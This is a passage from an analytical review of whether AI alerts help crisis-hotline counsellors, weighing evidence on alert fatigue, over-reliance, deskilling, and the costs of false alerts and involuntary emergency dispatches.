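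The changes in wording might not suit a hotline either. Asking more questions could help a counsellor who has stopped exploring the problem, but could make things worse if the counsellor is already rushing. More formal replies would probably be worse, since people seeking help already complain about messages that feel robotic.

Chang and colleagues did not measure whether the discussions stayed civil. As in the Dutch hotline trial, it is unclear whether the other person in the conversation was better off.

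### What has to be true for a warning to help

| Setting | What improved | Time to respond | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | Symptoms and dropout, slightly | Usually days | Sometimes, with support tools |
| Emergency calls | Nothing clearly | Seconds | Yes |
| Clinics | Decisions to assess risk, with pop-ups | The rest of the visit | Yes, for the next step |
| Online arguments | Time spent and wording | As long as the writer likes | No |

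Of the four settings, only psychotherapy has evidence that warnings improve the final outcome, and it is also the setting where the responder has the most time to respond. None of the four has good evidence that a warning during a live conversation makes that conversation end better.

Whether a warning helps seems to depend more on how often people would have missed the problem without it than on whether there is a known remedy. Clinicians rarely assessed suicide risk before the pop-ups, so there was a lot to gain. Dispatchers already recognised most cardiac arrests, and the alert made no clear difference even though they had the best remedy, so having one isn't enough. Therapists overlook nearly all the clients who will get worse, but many don't read the feedback, and those who do may not know how to help.

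A hotline could therefore estimate the possible benefit before it builds an alert, by multiplying three shares:

benefit = share of failing chats the counsellor hasn't noticed × share of those in which the alert changes the reply × share of those in which the new reply works

Suppose that 40 of 100 flagged chats would end in disengagement without an alert, as in the earlier example, and that the counsellor hasn't noticed the problem in half of them. If the alert changes the reply in half of those 20 chats, and the new reply keeps the person in the conversation one time in five, the alerts prevent two disengagements, and the rate falls from 40% to 38%. The three shares applied to the 40 chats (half, half and one in five) are invented, but none is especially pessimistic.

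Nobody has published the share of failing hotline chats that counsellors already spot without a warning, though it would be fairly easy to measure. Counsellors could read stored chats one message at a time and predict which people would leave, much as the student volunteers did with Reddit arguments. If they spotted most of the failing chats that the forecaster did, a warning would add little, and the hotline would do better to work on how counsellors respond once they notice a chat is failing.

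An effect this small would also require a larger trial. The plan in the previous section assumed a fall of 5 percentage points, which needed about 1,500 flagged chats in each group. By the same formula, detecting a fall of 2 points would take about 9,500 in each group, or some 53,000 chats in all. A service as large as Crisis Text Line could still collect that many, but most smaller hotlines would have to run the trial together.

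## Do counsellors come to ignore alerts, or to trust them too much?

Even accurate alerts can fail if staff stop responding to them or stop keeping watch for themselves. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert appears, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing as long as no alert appears. Staff with alert fatigue comply too little. Over-reliance means following wrong alerts or assuming too readily that nothing is wrong when no alert appears.

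### Often wrong, but rarely silent by mistake

How far staff should trust an alert depends on its positive predictive value. How far they should trust silence depends on the negative predictive value, the share of cases without an alert that really are free of the problem:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

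False alarms mostly lower the positive predictive value and misses mostly lower the negative predictive value, so the same software can often be wrong when it gives an alert and usually be right when it doesn't. In the earlier example of 100 chats, 20 of which end in disengagement, only 40% of alerts are correct. But of the 64 chats without an alert, only about 5 end in disengagement and the other 92% do not. A counsellor could reasonably learn to doubt the alerts and relax when there are none.

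The contrast is greater for immediate danger, because it is rare. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 chats with 10 people in danger, 8% of alerts were correct, while 891 of the 892 chats without an alert were free of danger. The second figure is high mostly because 99% of chats would be free of danger without any software. Counsellors therefore learn a lot about false alarms from experience but almost nothing about misses. A counsellor who took 50 chats every three months would meet about one person the software missed in five years, and might not recognise the case even then, because an anonymous service seldom learns what happened to someone afterwards.

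### The gauge experiment

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and misses affect different habits. They asked 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. This happened in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no help, and the other three had a voice alert with different kinds of error.

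| Voice alert | Failures announced | False alarms | Average response time when the alert was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alert) |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.37 seconds |

Students who got many false alarms took four times as long to respond to a correct alert as those with the perfect system. They were also slower than students with no alerts. They still responded to 93% of the correct alerts, so they probably checked the gauge each time before pressing the key. Students whose system often missed failures responded immediately when it raised an alert, and they caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

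Unexpectedly, false alarms weakened reliance too. The system with many false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the system was silent. They kept watching it anyway, and followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect system. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses, and may come to distrust the whole system. On a hotline, this might protect somewhat against over-reliance but leave counsellors with less attention for other chats.

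The experiment was small, with about eight students in each group. The false-alarm system also raised 72 alerts, compared with 40 for the perfect one, so the slower responses could be partly due to the extra interruptions. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect and learned after each trial whether they had been right. Counsellors seldom get such clear feedback. But 56% of the false-alarm system's alerts were correct, compared with 40% in the disengagement example.

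### Is a high override rate bad?

Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospital software that warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. Doctors override a warning when they dismiss it and carry on. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts, and notes that override rates have stayed high for 20 years.

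Many of those overrides were good decisions. In the reviewed studies, pharmacists and doctors who checked the records judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The range was wider for drug interactions, from 0% to 95%, so one hospital's override rate is a poor guide to another's. But some overrides seem to cause harm. Poly and colleagues list five studies that examined adverse drug effects, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of them.

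Clinicians who override an alert haven't necessarily ignored it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of them, but in 88% of those overrides they said they would measure the pressure again, check the patient's record or talk to the patient. A counsellor might also dismiss a risk alert and then ask about suicide in the next message. If the log recorded only the dismissal, the counsellor would appear to have ignored the alert.

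The override rate also doesn't show whether supervisors are using good judgement or ignoring alerts. Suppose two supervisors each receive 100 alerts, of which 40 are correct, and each dismisses 60. The first reads every chat and dismisses only the false alerts. The second is tired and dismisses alerts at random, so acts on only about 16 of the 40 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 60%. To tell them apart, a hotline needs to know what share of the correct alerts each supervisor acted on, so somebody has to review a sample of the alerts they dismissed.

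### Too many, too repetitive or too often wrong?

Doctors might override alerts because there are too many, because they have seen the same ones before, or because the alerts are usually wrong. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some of these causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and over 326,000 drug alerts.

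With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. If the extra reminders caused this drop, adding more can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With five reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 9.8%, and the clinician would accept 0.49 per visit.

About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every increase of five percentage points in the share of these repeats. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they couldn't check the accuracy of more than a million alerts by hand. The result therefore doesn't show whether clinicians disliked the repetition itself or had correctly learned that repeats were rarely informative.

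Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, although an earlier study that the paper cites found that responses to a different alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the reminders, which is hard to explain by overload. The study compared clinicians rather than changing anyone's alerts, so differences between their patients or clinics could explain some of these patterns.

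Alerts with information specific to the patient seem to do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and the rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign of fatigue. The paper's counts imply that they accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no record of taking such a painkiller before and 40% for those who had taken one. The genetic finding was equally true for both groups, but clinicians presumably gave it less weight when the patient seemed to have managed well on the drug.

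An alert can also be accurate but come at the wrong time. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. One clinician reported "no fatigue" because they had given up on the hospital's alerts altogether. A survey that asked staff only whether alerts tired them could therefore miss people who had stopped reading the alerts.

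*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a badly designed alert about suicidal thoughts, meant to prompt nurses to request a specialist assessment. Old diagnoses such as depression on the patient's general problem list triggered it, whatever the reason for the current admission. Nurses also couldn't act from within the alert. Those who ignored it might have seemed to have alert fatigue, even though the fault was in the rule that triggered it.

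### With several chats open

None of the hotline studies described so far measured whether counsellors responded less to alerts over time. Supportiv's moderators rejected 54% of the software's flags in 2024, but a single figure for the year can't show a trend.

The number of alerts is likely to be a bigger problem for supervisors than for counsellors. In the earlier example, a counsellor received fewer than two a week, while a supervisor received about 14 an hour, or more than 100 in an eight-hour shift. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who got fewer than 10. The nurses' own reports are weak evidence, and those with more alerts may have worked on harder wards, but the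 supervisor in the example would get far more than 20 per shift.

Some clinicians find much smaller numbers of alerts excessive. For *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022) held focus groups about possible suicide-risk alerts with 40 hospital staff in Boston. Twenty-one said they already received too many automated alerts, but only 14 received more than 20 a week, so at least seven thought 20 or fewer a week was too many. Some also worried that suicide-risk alerts would add to alert fatigue.

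Counsellors may also lose confidence because they see so few alerts. If 40% of alerts are correct, the first three will all be false for about one counsellor in five (0.6³ = 22%). At fewer than two alerts a week, those counsellors could take months to regain trust in the software. Telling counsellors beforehand how many false alerts to expect might help, because three in a row would then surprise them less.

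Having several chats open probably makes these problems worse. In the gauge experiment, false alarms about one task made students do worse at the other. Similarly, a false alert about one chat could slow the counsellor's replies in the others. Ancker and colleagues found that busy clinicians accepted as many reminders as others, but this offers little reassurance about simultaneous chats. They counted patients and visits over a year, and a clinician usually sees those patients one at a time.

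Software may also be least dependable when a counsellor is busiest. On the Indian WhatsApp line, 17 of 20 interviewees said feeling overloaded prompted them to turn to the copilot. But one of the technical problems Pham and colleagues list is that its drafts were less accurate when counsellors handled several cases at once. They don't say how often this happened.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of the effects of alerts from worn sensors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and 4 a mixture. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alerts, and some staff deliberately switched them off. A forecaster that runs only during chats would not send alarms all night, as a worn sensor can, but a supervisor watching dozens of chats could face a similar stream of alerts.

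### How much does over-reliance cost?

Whether alerts still help after staff change their habits depends on how those habits combine. The table uses the 20 failing chats from the earlier example, and the software flags 14.6 of them. It assumes staff would notice half of any group of failing chats on their own, and would always notice the problem if they read the alert.

| What staff do | Failing chats noticed, out of 20 |
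|---|---|
| Work without alerts | 10.0 |
| Read every alert and keep their own watch | 17.3 |
| Dismiss half the alerts unread but keep their own watch | 13.7 |
| Read every alert but stop their own watch | 14.6 |
| Dismiss half the alerts unread and stop their own watch | 7.3 |

With these numbers, if staff either ignored some alerts or kept a less careful watch themselves, the benefit would shrink, but the hotline would still notice more failing chats than it did without alerts. If they did both, it would notice fewer than it did without alerts. The gauge experiment gives some reason to think this combination is uncommon, because students who distrusted the alerts kept a closer watch. However, they had only one gauge to check, whereas a supervisor with 40 open chats can't read them all and will naturally spend the time on those with an alert.

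Staff may also follow alerts they would have rejected on their own, a tendency called automation bias. The students in the gauge experiment acted on 35% of the false alarms, although they knew false alarms were common and could check the gauge. Agreeing with the software can feel safer because an expert who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision, as Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, explains in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. A hotline supervisor would be in the same position if someone died after the supervisor dismissed an alert. Supportiv's moderators, however, seem to have felt free to disagree.

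The best evidence on whether people miss what software doesn't flag comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on live video of the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when such software was on. They may have been waiting for the marks instead of searching the whole image.

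This could be serious if the marks draw attention to the wrong things. A letter to a medical journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), re-examined a three-year Japanese study in which doctors used the software for some examinations but not others. They found invasive cancer more than twice as often without it, as well as more of the larger growths. The letter suggests that the software distracted doctors by marking many tiny, harmless growths. That is possible, but the study didn't assign patients at random. Although the letter describes the groups as well matched, patients who already seemed more likely to have cancer might have been examined without the software more often.

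Similarly, a counsellor busy responding to a warning about tone in a chat might overlook a mention of pills. The risk would be higher if the hotline used one alert for both problems, because the counsellor might assume that no alert meant neither problem was present.

### Does unaided skill fade?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who used detection software on some days and not on others. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after they had got used to the software, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

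Other changes could explain this apparent rapid loss of skill. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

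Zhou adds that the paper doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Patients examined after the software arrived were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after exposure (odds ratio 0.69), but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the groups.

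Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any software, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). If they had only become less skilled at working unaided, one might expect the software to make up for it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without the software. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, although there were too few for a reliable comparison.

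A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software, and measured the share in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
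|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and by then they also had more than a year of extra ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

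The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their results are also consistent with a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

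Direct evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study that measured performance without AI after exposure to it, the Polish one. It did not count the Norwegian trial. The case for lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, but a short-term change in habits is plausible enough for a hotline to plan for it. Counsellors may have to work without the tool when the software breaks down or when they move from text to phone, where it might not be available.

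One counsellor on the Indian WhatsApp line feared that relying on the copilot would leave them without the skills they needed for calls. In the interviews, 11 of 20 people raised concerns about losing skill. But in the survey, 69.6% of 56 counsellors agreed that the copilot improved their counselling skills, and 7.1% disagreed.

These answers are compatible, since someone can feel that a tool improves their work and still worry about depending on it. The survey left out non-users, one of whom told the interviewers that they avoided the copilot to learn the work properly. Interviews also give people more room to raise a worry, and only 3.6% of survey respondents mentioned skill development as a concern in their written answers.

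Neither method measured skill. A counsellor who sees a good draft appear under their name may feel more capable without having learned to write one. Newcomers rated skill enhancement highest, averaging 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.57 among people with over three years' experience. They may have learned the most or been the least able to judge. A hotline could test whether skill improves by having counsellors answer simulated chats without the copilot, before they first use it and again some months later, and comparing their results with those of counsellors who never had it.

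### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Reducing the number of alerts** has the strongest support, because in a large set of records, acceptance was lower when clinicians received more alerts and when more of those alerts were repeats. Ancker and colleagues recommend removing repeats first, and mention a study in which override rates fell after a hospital discontinued irrelevant alerts. But a lower override rate doesn't prove that staff are paying more attention. If clinicians accept 26% of new reminders and no repeats, and repeats make up 26% of the total, the overall acceptance rate is 19%. Removing the repeats raises the rate to 26%, although clinicians still accept the same number of reminders.

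A hotline could limit repeats by raising one alert per chat and another only if something important changes. It could also hold back alerts about risks that the counsellor has already recorded. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* lists repeated alerts and overlap with known risks among the main factors that determine how much extra work alerts create. Neither limit should apply to an alert about immediate danger that nobody has responded to.

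The nurses' reports suggest that more than 20 alerts per shift may be too many, but the study didn't test a limit. A simple cap could be dangerous, because a supervisor who received 14 alerts an hour would reach a cap of 20 in less than an hour and a half, then get no more alerts that shift, however serious the risk. Setting the alert threshold so that the expected number is manageable avoids this, because the software can still raise an alert late in the shift.

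*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, the July 2026 review that describes the nurses, also lists more elaborate options, such as ranking alerts by severity, asking for a reason for overriding a serious one, or having software learn which alerts each person ignores. It notes that each has been shown to be feasible only at single sites. Learning from ignored alerts seems a poor choice for a hotline, since the software could learn to hide correct alerts from a supervisor who was too tired to read them.

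Staff in the Boston focus groups wanted to see which facts about a patient had raised the risk score, and Poly and colleagues also recommend explaining why an alert appeared. These are sensible preferences, but neither study tested whether showing reasons led to better decisions. Reasons should at least make alerts faster to check, and checking was where the students with many false alarms lost time. They could also make a wrong alert more persuasive, so a hotline should test whether showing reasons helps counsellors reject more false alerts as well as accept more correct ones.

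**Recording judgement first** means that the counsellor rates the risk before seeing the software's estimate. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before they can rely on a tool. Budzyń and colleagues mention it, along with explanations, as a topic for future studies. The delay would be hard to justify when someone may have taken an overdose, and a counsellor can't stop to fill in a rating before every reply.

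Asking counsellors to record their own judgement of risk before they see the alert would be more practical in a random sample of chats than in every chat, with an exception for immediate danger. The hotline would then learn how often counsellors had already noticed what the software flagged, which it needs to know to estimate the benefit of alerts. It could also test the next model on risk labels that the alert hadn't influenced.

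Regular work without the tool may not be enough to preserve unaided skill. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of their examinations without the software after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell, although exposure to the software may not have caused the fall. Practice with feedback may be more effective. It helped novices in the trial by Louie and colleagues, but that trial did not test whether it protects people who later use AI in live work. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, sets out training for gaining and maintaining competence with AI, but it is based on expert agreement, not a trial.

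The most direct way for a hotline to find out what its software misses is to audit the chats it didn't flag. Software can easily count the unflagged chats in which the person disengaged, but somebody has to read the chats to find people in immediate danger. At a rate of one missed person per 892 unflagged chats, reviewers would need to read about 2,700 chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could find misses sooner by concentrating on chats that scored just below the alert threshold, while still reading some at random in case the model gave a very low score to someone in danger.

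The missed cases would also be useful for training. The students whose system missed many failures knew it did, and they caught nearly all of those failures by watching the gauge. Misses on a hotline would be much rarer, so counsellors would find it harder to stay watchful. But if supervisors regularly discussed anonymised cases with them, counsellors would at least know what kinds of danger the software tends to miss.

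## What can a wrong or unwanted alert cost the person seeking help?

An alert affects the person seeking help only once a counsellor or supervisor acts on it. If the alert is false, they may ask about suicide at the wrong moment, hand the chat to a stranger, or send police to someone who was in no danger. Even a correct alert can lead to an emergency visit that the person didn't want and that makes things worse.

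### A question at the wrong moment

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, so a false risk alert doesn't add that question. But it can bring the question forward, perhaps to before the person has explained why they got in touch. If the person then mentions suicidal thoughts from the past few days, the counsellor has to complete a full safety assessment, which can take up much of the conversation.

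*The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had lived through mental health crises. One interviewee said the call got "sidetracked onto whether or not it was an emergency". Another said that being asked whether they were safe, while feeling suicidal, might make them hang up. A false risk alert that prompts such questions could therefore cause the disengagement that a conversation alert is meant to prevent. Others weighed up what to disclose because they feared an unwanted visit. If people write more guardedly because they expect software to flag them, the software will also have less information to assess.

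These participants are not a random sample, and Trans Lifeline, a hotline that opposes emergency visits without consent, helped fund the work. But a study from inside the system found something similar. In *Collaboration and consent in decisions to initiate emergency dispatches for suicide risk*, Denneson, Tompkins and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 veterans who had received an emergency visit and 35 staff of the Veterans Crisis Line. The veterans had often called for emotional support, and the risk assessment surprised them. The study identified changing the timing of the assessment as one improvement.

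Leigh and colleagues want hotlines to abandon suicide risk assessments. They cite a meta-analysis of 50 years of research in which such assessments predicted later suicide no better than chance. Much of that research followed people for years, though, while a counsellor needs to know whether someone is at risk tonight.

No hotline appears to have measured how a needless takeover by a supervisor affects the person seeking help. The harm from a wrong alert probably depends on whether the person notices the response to it. A private note to the counsellor causes a short delay at most, but a supervisor who takes over the chat makes the person start again with someone new.

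### How often do hotlines call emergency services?

The most detailed US figures come from Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that administers 988. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) combines reports from centres that recorded what happened on calls where someone was at imminent risk. For veterans, *Analysis of veterans crisis line data* (Britton, Bohnert and colleagues) counts every contact over two years. Crisis Text Line publishes its own totals in *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), and spunout publishes those for the Irish text line Text About It in *250,000 Conversations* (2026).

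| Service | Period | Contacts | Emergency services called | Without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 988, local centres that reported | 2019–23 | 1,968,317 calls | 2.0% | 0.8% to 1.1% |
| 988, national backup centres | 2019–23 | 1,155,584 calls | 1.7% | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| Veterans Crisis Line | 2019–20 | 1,437,543 | 4.0% | Not given |
| Crisis Text Line | To 2023 | Not given | About 1% | Not given |
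| Text About It | 2020–25 | 250,000 | 1.2% | Not given |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from Drapeau's counts. The lower figure in each range includes only visits that centres recorded as involuntary. The higher one adds cases in which responders couldn't find the person, because the records don't show whether those people had agreed to a visit.

988 received 460,264 calls in September 2025. If the local centres' rates still held, emergency services would have gone out about 9,000 times that month, including 3,800 to 5,100 times without consent. This projection is rough because 84 to 92 local centres sent data while Vibrant paid them to, but only 20 still did by late 2023.

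Leigh and colleagues think the official figure of under 2% is much too low, citing a 2022 survey in which states reported sending police to 3.6% of calls on average, with a maximum of 17.3%. The newer edition, NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025), gives an average of 1.4% and a maximum of 6.0%. Both editions include crisis lines outside 988, so neither can establish the rate for 988 alone. Leigh and colleagues' complaint about secrecy is better supported. The federal agency that oversees 988 took two years to acknowledge their first request for records, and then released nothing about emergency visits.

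In 2007 data that Drapeau quotes, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, but a gap that wide suggests that their staff also had different standards. A model trained on the second centre's decisions would raise the alarm far more readily than one trained on the first's.

Alerts could raise or lower these rates. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 chats, a risk model raised 99 false alerts. If supervisors correctly rejected 97 of them but sent emergency services to the other two people without consent, involuntary visits would rise by 25% on a line that already made 8 per 1,000 contacts. But an early alert could also give the counsellor more time to agree on a plan with the person. Among imminent-risk calls at the local centres, 25.3% ended in a voluntary visit and 24.8% in an involuntary one, so counsellors might be able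 to persuade many more callers to accept help voluntarily. To know which effect was larger, a hotline would have to count both kinds of visit before and after introducing alerts.

### What happens after the visit

In *Behavioral Health Care Use After Initiation of Emergency Dispatches*, Britton, Bohnert and colleagues (2025) linked the medical records of 217,541 veterans to their contacts with the crisis line. Among veterans who had used the veterans' mental health services in the past year, 85.9% used them in the month after an emergency visit, as did 62.2% of those who hadn't. Veterans who received a visit were also more likely to enter a psychiatric hospital than similar veterans who didn't receive one. Some of that difference is presumably due to greater need, because staff send help to the people who sound most in danger, and medical records don't include what they said on the phone.

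*Ambivalence About Receiving an Emergency Dispatch Following Crisis Line Contact* (2025) reports interviews with 40 veterans who had emergency services sent to them after contacting a crisis line. They felt that the line had helped them cope and may have saved their lives, but they also described police involvement as hostile and said it might have kept them from contacting the line again.

Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, describes how a single visit from responders harmed a man it calls S. He did not know that the hotline could trace his call. Responders took him away from work in front of his colleagues, and he spent several hours in a veterans' hospital before his brother-in-law picked him up. He then received an ambulance bill for $1,050. Three months later his employer laid him off, and he wonders whether the incident was part of the reason. He says he no longer trusts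 the hotline, which had been his most reliable source of help.

Some people who have never called also fear such visits. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that 988 would send police. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* puts the figure from the Pew survey at about one in five. An alert system that led to more visits could therefore deter people from calling, even if it never flagged them.

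There is also some evidence that forced hospital stays can be dangerous in borderline cases. Economists led by Emanuel at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied people whom some physicians would hospitalise against their will and others would not. In this group, hospitalisation nearly doubled both the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months and the chance of being charged with a violent crime. Lost earnings and housing may partly explain these results.

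The study covered one local system and people who had already reached a physician, not hotline callers. Many emergency visits also don't end in hospital. The study is still relevant because an alert is most likely to change a decision in borderline cases. In a clear emergency, the supervisor would probably call for help without an alert.

Nobody seems to know whether emergency visits reduce suicides. *A Multi-Method Examination of Veteran Crisis Line Emergency Dispatches* describes a project to find out by linking visits to later deaths, but the results do not appear to have been published.

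### Why hotlines still send help

988 Lifeline (2024) describes its primary mission as preventing the suicide of people who use the line. Under its safety policy, counsellors should try the least invasive option first. They may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when an attempt is under way or when someone at imminent risk won't or can't act to stay safe.

The network adopted guidelines on imminent risk after research showed that counsellors did too little. In a study that Drapeau describes, researchers listened to calls at US crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in only 6 cases. Another 8 callers changed their minds, but in 10 cases the counsellor took no steps towards a rescue. By 2012, a study of eight centres found that emergency services went to 76.8% of attempts in progress.

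Drapeau doubts that hotlines could abolish involuntary visits because, he told CBS News, someone who is injured in an attempt during a call needs a response. Leigh and colleagues want to abolish the visits, arguing that they expose people to violence and take away their control when they are most vulnerable. They also argue that hotlines should explain at the start of every conversation that such a visit is possible.

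The hotlines' case is very strong for an overdose in progress, where minutes matter and the person may lose consciousness, but weaker for someone who has a plan but hasn't acted, because a longer conversation might still work. At Crisis Text Line, about 3% of conversations involved imminent risk, and the service says 69% of those people calmed down enough during the conversation to need no emergency call. That figure is the service's own judgement and doesn't show how those people fared afterwards. But it means even a correct alert about imminent risk should usually lead to more conversation before any call to the police.

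As a safeguard, the 988 policy requires a supervisor to review every request for an emergency visit, ideally within 72 hours. If the review also recorded whether an alert had appeared and what the counsellor thought before seeing it, the hotline could find out how many visits the software had influenced.

### When the software misses someone

A miss in queue ranking means that someone in danger waits with everyone else. Standard results from queueing theory give a rough idea of how much longer. They assume that people arrive at random at a steady average rate, that chats in both groups take similar amounts of time, and that nobody gives up:

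wait if ranked high = ordinary wait × (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *h*)

wait if ranked low = ordinary wait ÷ (1 − *h*)

The ordinary wait is the average wait when counsellors answer people in order of arrival, *b* is the share of their time that counsellors are busy, and *h* is the share of their time that they spend on people ranked high. If the ordinary wait is 12 minutes and counsellors are busy 95% of the time, including 20% of the time with people ranked high, someone ranked high would wait 45 seconds on average and someone ranked low would wait 15 minutes.

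A person in danger whom the software missed would wait over 14 minutes longer than if it had flagged them, but only 3 minutes longer than if the hotline had no software. False alerts lengthen the wait for people ranked low. If the software ranked so many people high that they took up half of the counsellors' time, someone ranked low would wait 24 minutes, twice the ordinary wait. On a very busy night, when people arrive faster than counsellors can answer, those ranked low might not get a reply until the rush was over.

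These differences shrink when waits are short, as on Text About It, where 86% of people reached a volunteer in under five minutes. A hotline could also limit the harm by setting a maximum wait for everyone, whatever their score. Once a chat begins, the counsellor may notice what the software missed, unless the lack of an alert has made them less watchful.

### Do the errors fall evenly?

No hotline appears to have published an alert system's error rates by language, dialect, age or ethnicity. There are reasons to expect differences, such as the doubts about emotion labels for African American Language described earlier and the Lebanese model's reliance on English translation, which could lose an idiom or a hint. But neither shows how large the differences would be.

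A model can have high overall sensitivity and still miss far more people in one group than in another. Suppose that a model catches 90% of people in danger who write in standard English and 60% of those who write in a dialect (invented figures). If one in ten of the people in danger writes in the dialect, the overall sensitivity is 87%.

By the rule of thumb used earlier for trials, a hotline could detect a gap of this size with about 33 people in danger from each group. If 1% of chats involve immediate danger and 10% are in the dialect, it would need about 33,000 chats in all. Judging by its 2023 report, Crisis Text Line has nearly 50,000 conversations a month, so it could collect that many in about three weeks. For a language used in only 1% of chats, it would need about 330,000, which would take about seven months.

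Knowing who belongs to which group is harder. In the Indian helpline data behind *Are you an AI?*, only about a third of the 75,777 conversations have a recorded age and about a quarter have a recorded gender, judging by the counts in the paper's table. People may have good reasons not to tell an anonymous service more about themselves.

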